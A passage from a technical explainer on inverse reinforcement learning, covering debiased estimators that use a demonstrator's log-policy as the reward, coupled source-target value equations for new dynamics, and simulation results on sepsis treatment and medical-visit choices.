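Without observed rewards, a doubly robust estimator can't check its reward model, but IRL data include the demonstrator's actions. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the log of its policy can serve as the reward in the source environment, and the recorded actions can reveal errors in an estimate of that policy. Van der Laan and colleagues used this idea to develop a correction in 2025 and revised it in November 2026.

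### Actions in place of rewards

The one-step demonstrator from earlier chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20%, so the more common action's reward is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. An analyst's classifier wrongly estimates these probabilities as 70% and 30%, so using its log-probabilities as rewards gives a difference of only about 0.85.

To evaluate the policy that always takes the common action, the analyst starts from the classifier's value, log 0.7 = −0.36. Each record then adds a correction of 1/0.7 − 1 = 0.43 if the demonstrator took the common action and −1 otherwise. These corrections would average zero if the classifier were correct. Here they average 0.8 × 0.43 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.14, which raises the estimate to −0.21, close to the correct value of log 0.8 = −0.22. The same procedure lowers the rare action's value from −1.20 to −1.54, closer to the correct value of −1.61.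 The corrected difference between the two actions' values is therefore 1.32.

The table repeats the calculation for other classifiers, assuming unlimited records. The correct difference is always 1.39.

| Classifier's probability for the common action | Difference before correction | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.20 |
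| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.09 |

The demonstrator's policy is π₀, the classifier's estimate of it is π̂₀, and the error in the log-policy is u = log π₀ − log π̂₀. For a given action, the corrections average π₀/π̂₀ − 1 = e^u − 1 = u + u²/2 + …. Adding the corrections cancels u but leaves an error of about u²/2. More records don't remove this error if the classifier has the wrong form, because u then never shrinks.

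### Many steps

In a longer task, the quantity to estimate is the value of some policy π with log π₀ as the reward. It depends on the demonstrator's policy and on the dynamics, and each needs its own correction. The estimate of van der Laan and colleagues is the sum of three averages:

- V̂(s₀), over the recorded starting states
- ω̂(s) × π(a | s)/π̂₀(a | s) × [log π̂₀(a | s) + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a)], over the recorded transitions
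- ω̂(s) × [π(a | s)/π̂₀(a | s) − 1], over the same transitions

Q̂ and V̂ are the estimated values of π. The ratio ω(s) is π's discounted number of visits to state s, divided by the share of the records in s.

The second average is the usual doubly robust correction, with log π̂₀ in place of the observed reward. It corrects Q̂ for failing to satisfy Bellman's equation, for example because the analyst misjudged the dynamics. It can't correct errors in the reward, because Q̂ was fitted to the same log π̂₀. The third average corrects those errors, using the method from the one-step example.

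If the classifier is right, the estimate has the familiar double protection, so it is correct if either Q̂ or ω̂ is.

A wrong classifier removes this protection. Let w(s, a) be the full weight ω(s)π(a | s)/π₀(a | s), with ŵ as its estimate, and let B(s, a) be the amount by which Q̂ misses Bellman's equation when the true log-policy is the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the bias of the estimate is

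E[(w − ŵ) B] + R, where |R| ≤ K × E[(log π̂₀ − log π₀)²]

for some constant K. The first part is a product of two errors, so it disappears if either the weights or Q̂ are right. The second part disappears only if the classifier is right.

In the one-step example, suppose the analyst has the correct Q̂, which gives the right difference of 1.39. Correcting it with the 70% classifier changes the answer to 1.44. A strictly doubly robust estimator would have kept the right answer. This one is only "debiased", meaning that small errors in the fitted models have a much smaller effect on the result.

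The classifier's error has to shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of trajectories, because the bias depends on the square of that error and has to shrink faster than the estimate's sampling error, which is proportional to 1/√n. With 10,000 trajectories, a typical error of 0.1 in the log-policy would add about 0.01 to the bias, which is comparable to the sampling error. If the errors shrink fast enough, the estimate is as precise as any regular estimator can be in large samples, and the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is valid. As with the standard estimator, the models have to be fitted on different data from those used to compute the corrections.

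The correction applies to one number at a time, such as the value of a given policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* recovers a whole reward function and has no such correction, so the policy error and the Q error add up in its error bound.

### Simulated and real choices

Van der Laan and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with two continuous state variables and four actions. They estimated the value of a fixed policy and of the policy a soft-optimal agent would adopt after a change such as losing one of its actions.

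The second task needs a further correction because the policy depends on the estimated reward. A soft-optimal policy maximises reward plus entropy, but the estimate counts only the reward, so a small error in the policy can change its value proportionately. The correction removes this effect and leaves an error that depends on the squared error in the soft values that define the policy.

The table shows the root-mean-square error with and without the corrections, and how often the 95% intervals contained the true value, over 300 repetitions.

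| Policy | Trajectories | Error without corrections | Error with corrections | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2,500 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 93.7% |
| Fixed | 5,000 | 0.110 | 0.084 | 91.3% |
| Fixed | 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 97.0% |
| Soft-optimal | 2,500 | 0.130 | 0.072 | 90.0% |
| Soft-optimal | 5,000 | 0.093 | 0.047 | 91.3% |
| Soft-optimal | 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 94.3% |

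For the fixed policy, the corrections made almost no difference with 2,500 trajectories and nearly halved the error with 10,000. All the fitted models were flexible, so these results don't show how much damage a classifier of the wrong form would do.

They also applied the method to 731 illness episodes from a 1987 survey of American medical spending, in which employed people chose each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Forbidding visits in the first three days lowered the expected discounted number of visits by about 0.22. It also raised the estimated value of people's choices by 0.38, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.46 at a daily discount of 0.9. The higher value doesn't mean that the patients would be better off, because the estimate leaves out the private reasons that the model treats as random shocks. Once these are counted, people who choose optimally can't gain from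 losing an option.

### Precision without transfer

These corrections address estimation error but don't resolve the ambiguity of the reward. After the buttons in the two-state world swap effects, moving from A to B looks 9 worse than staying in A under the log-policy, when it is really 9 better. With enough demonstrations, an analyst would get a very narrow confidence interval around −9.

A true normalisation fixes the sign. Van der Laan and colleagues also derive an estimator for normalised rewards, with one more Bellman equation and one more set of weights. The estimator allows a new discount but evaluates policies under the source dynamics, and the squared policy error remains.

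### Source and target equations

Hao and colleagues study what happens to estimation errors when the target has different dynamics. They have demonstrations from the source and a separate set of transitions from the target, without rewards. Let μ be the reference policy and g its assumed average reward in each state. With the source temperature set to 1, three equations lead from the demonstrator's policy to the target's soft values:

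q₁(s, a) = log π₀(a | s) − g(s) + γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) Σ μ(b | s′) q₁(s′, b)

r(s, a) = q₁(s, a) − Σ μ(b | s) q₁(s, b) + g(s)

q₂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for source and target, and V₂ is the soft value of q₂ at the target's temperature. GenPQR solves the first two equations, and the third is ordinary soft planning with the resulting reward.

The obvious method has two stages. The learner solves the source equation, calculates the reward and then treats it as known while solving the target equation. The coupled method solves both equations at once:

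min over q₁, q₂ of max over l₁, l₂ of (β/2)‖q₁‖² + ½‖q₂‖² + ⟨l₁, b₁(q₁)⟩ + ⟨l₂, b₂(q₁, q₂)⟩.

The residuals b₁ and b₂, estimated from the data, are the right side of the source or target equation minus the left. The weight functions l₁ and l₂ grow where an equation fails, which pushes q₁ and q₂ towards a solution. The squared terms favour small, stable solutions. Angle brackets denote averages over the records. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the two methods give the same answer.

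They differ when the learner has not fully solved the source equation. Near the solution, the coupled method behaves as if it used the adjusted target residual

b₂(q₁, q₂) + (I − Π_μ)(I − γ₁P₁^μ)⁻¹ b₁(q₁),

where Π_μ averages over the reference policy's actions in the current state and P₁^μ does so in the next state. The added term calculates how much reward error the leftover source residual has caused and cancels it.

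In the two-state world, let the reference action be "stay", with its true rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B. The exact q₁ is −12.4 for both buttons in A, which gives the correct reward of 0 for pressing "go" there. If the learner stops early with a value of −10.4 for "go" in A, the two-stage method gives this button a reward of 2, and after the swap its agent stays in A forever to collect that reward. But the source residual for "go" in A is −2, so the adjusted equation subtracts 2 and restores the correct reward.

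Suppose the learner solves the source equation exactly but estimates from a small sample that "go" in A leads to B only 90% of the time. It then computes a reward of 0.09 for "go" in A. The source residual is zero because the learner calculates it with the same wrong dynamics, so coupling makes no correction.

| Cause of error | Two-stage method | Coupled method |
|---|---|---|
| Source equation not fully solved | Passes into the target | Cancels to first order |
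| Source dynamics misestimated | Passes into the target | Passes into the target |
| Target dynamics misestimated | Remains | Remains |
| Demonstrator's policy misestimated | Passes into the target | Passes into the target |

Hao and colleagues' main theorems treat the demonstrator's policy as known. In an appendix, they derive an extra correction that can remove the first-order effect of misestimating that policy. They also warn that coupling does not necessarily perform better in every finite sample, because it solves a larger estimation problem.

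Coupling is therefore most useful when the source equation is hard to solve accurately, as it is with neural networks. If the states and actions are few enough to list and the data cover them, the source equation is a set of linear equations that a learner could solve directly, which would remove the residual.

### The sepsis simulation

Hao and colleagues compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The discount was 0.95 in the source and 0.975 in the target. The dynamics differed only slightly, with an average of 1.5% of the probability moved to different next states. Each method had 25,000 episodes from the target and between 2,500 and 12,500 from the source, each 20 steps long.

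These results use 2,500 source episodes and a target temperature of 0.05, and are averaged over 100 runs. The offset version of coupling starts from the two-stage solution and learns joint adjustments to it. All errors are mean squared errors.

| Measure | Two-stage | Coupled, offset version | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret in the target | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Error in target state values, all states weighted equally | 83.38 | 6.42 | 6.74 |
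| Error in target action values, weighted by the data | 5.41 | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| Error in the reward, weighted by the data | 5.63 | 18.62 | 4.76 |

Coupling cut the error in the state values by 92% but reduced regret by less than 2%, because the two-stage method chose nearly the same actions even though its estimates of their value were very inaccurate. Hao and colleagues split the error in the state values into a part from misestimating the value of the chosen actions and a part from choosing different actions from the best policy. The first part was 82.74 for the two-stage method and 6.72 for the coupled one. The second was about 0.016 for both.

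An error that is the same for every action in a state changes the estimated value but not the choice of action. Weighting all states equally also makes the improvement look larger, because errors in rarely visited states count as much as errors in frequently visited ones. When the data determined the weights, the error in the action values fell by only 41%.

The better value estimates could still help a hospital decide whether to adopt a new policy, but coupling made little difference here to the choice of treatments. The remaining regret must have other causes. One possible cause is the estimate of the demonstrator's policy, which the experimenters made by counting actions, without the extra correction from their appendix.

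The reward errors also show that accurate target values don't imply an accurate reward. The offset version's reward was far worse than the two-stage method's, mainly because it was inaccurate for the no-treatment action, the reference for all the others. When Hao and colleagues removed the penalty on q₁ by setting β to zero, the coupled methods still did well in the target, but their source values and rewards became much less accurate. A reward from the coupled method may therefore work poorly in a third environment, even if it worked well in the second.

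The advantage of coupling persisted when the average change in the dynamics rose to 8.8%. But the experiment doesn't include a cloned policy, so it can't show whether learning a reward was better than cloning. It also scores policies under the normalised reward instead of the simulator's own patient outcomes, so a false normalisation would not have shown up in the regret.

### Coverage and normalisation

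The guarantees of Hao and colleagues depend on what the two sets of records cover:

- The source records must include the states and actions that the reference policy would reach. With no treatment as the reference, doctors must sometimes have left patients untreated in every relevant kind of state.
- The target records must include the states and actions that the best target policy would reach.
- For the coupled method, the source records must include those states and actions too. The two-stage guarantee instead needs the source records to cover everything in the target records, and the target records to cover policies between the true and the estimated one.
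- The best target policy must give every action at least some minimum probability.

The source and target must also have the same reward, and that reward must satisfy the normalisation. The demonstrator's temperature must be known, and the learner's candidate functions must include the true ones.

Under these conditions, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. At the sepsis simulation's lowest temperature, the bound multiplies the error in the action values by at least 6,400 times the largest possible value, so it is too loose to explain the small regrets in the experiment.

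Van der Laan and colleagues also assume that every action has at least some minimum probability in every state, and that any state can follow any state and action with a probability density above some minimum. The second assumption formally excludes most mazes and the two-state world, where each button always leads to the same place. The calculations for the two-state world work without this assumption, so it may be stronger than necessary.

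### What an actor-critic would need

The critic of Islam and colleagues uses an observed reward in every update. Putting a predicted reward in its place gives an ordinary actor-critic trained on a learned reward, as in Arnob's off-policy version of AIRL, and nothing in it corrects the prediction. An actor-critic with the corrections described here would need these steps:

1. Split the demonstrations by whole trajectories into one part for fitting models, one for calculating corrections and one for the final evaluation.
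2. Fit a classifier for the demonstrator's policy. Its squared error will remain whatever else the algorithm does, so this is the most important model to get right.
3. Choose the reward. If the learner will act under the demonstrator's dynamics and discount, the log-policy is enough. Otherwise the designer has to supply a normalisation, and the algorithm has to solve the source equation as well.
4. Fit a critic for the current policy with this reward, using transitions from the environment where the learner will act.
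5. Estimate how often the current policy visits each state, compared with the records used for each correction.
6. Calculate the corrected policy gradient and update the policy. DR-Off-PAC shows how to do this for the standard correction, but the correction for the demonstrator's policy adds another term to differentiate.
7. Return to step 4, because each new policy has a different value to correct. At the end, evaluate the final policy on the unused demonstrations.

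The replay buffer complicates step 5. Van der Laan and colleagues use one set of records for everything, but an actor-critic's buffer contains the learner's own actions, which give no information about what the demonstrator wants. The correction for the demonstrator's policy must therefore use the demonstrations, while the correction for the critic can use the buffer, and each correction needs its own density ratio.

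The last step matters because the confidence intervals apply to a policy fixed in advance or to the soft-optimal policy. An actor-critic searches many policies for one with a high estimated value, so it tends to choose one whose value it overestimates from its data.

Rare actions could make this worse. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action 1% of the time in a one-step task, and the classifier estimates 0.3%. The log-policy reward is then 1.2 too low, and the correction makes it 1.1 too high. If the classifier instead estimates 3%, the reward is 1.1 too high before the correction and 0.4 too high after it. When Q̂ comes from the same classifier, as here, the leftover error is never negative, so the correction can make rare actions look better than they are. An actor might then shift towards these actions, which also have the largest weights and the least data. Limiting how far the policy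 can move from the demonstrator's would reduce this risk, but it would also limit how much the learner can improve on the demonstrator.

Handling continuous actions and using an actor-critic under new dynamics would both take more theory. Both sets of guarantees assume a finite set of actions, but DDPG, TD3 and SAC are mostly used to control robots with continuous actions, which van der Laan and colleagues leave to future work. For new dynamics, the coupled method solves directly for the best soft values in the target. An actor-critic would have to replace these with the values of its current policy, update the source and target equations as that policy changes, and include the correction for the estimated demonstrator.

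No published algorithm appears to combine these parts, so the construction is untested. A useful first experiment would hide the true reward and compare the corrected algorithm with a behavioural clone and the same actor-critic without corrections. It should include a classifier that is deliberately too simple, because the corrections can't remove the resulting error.
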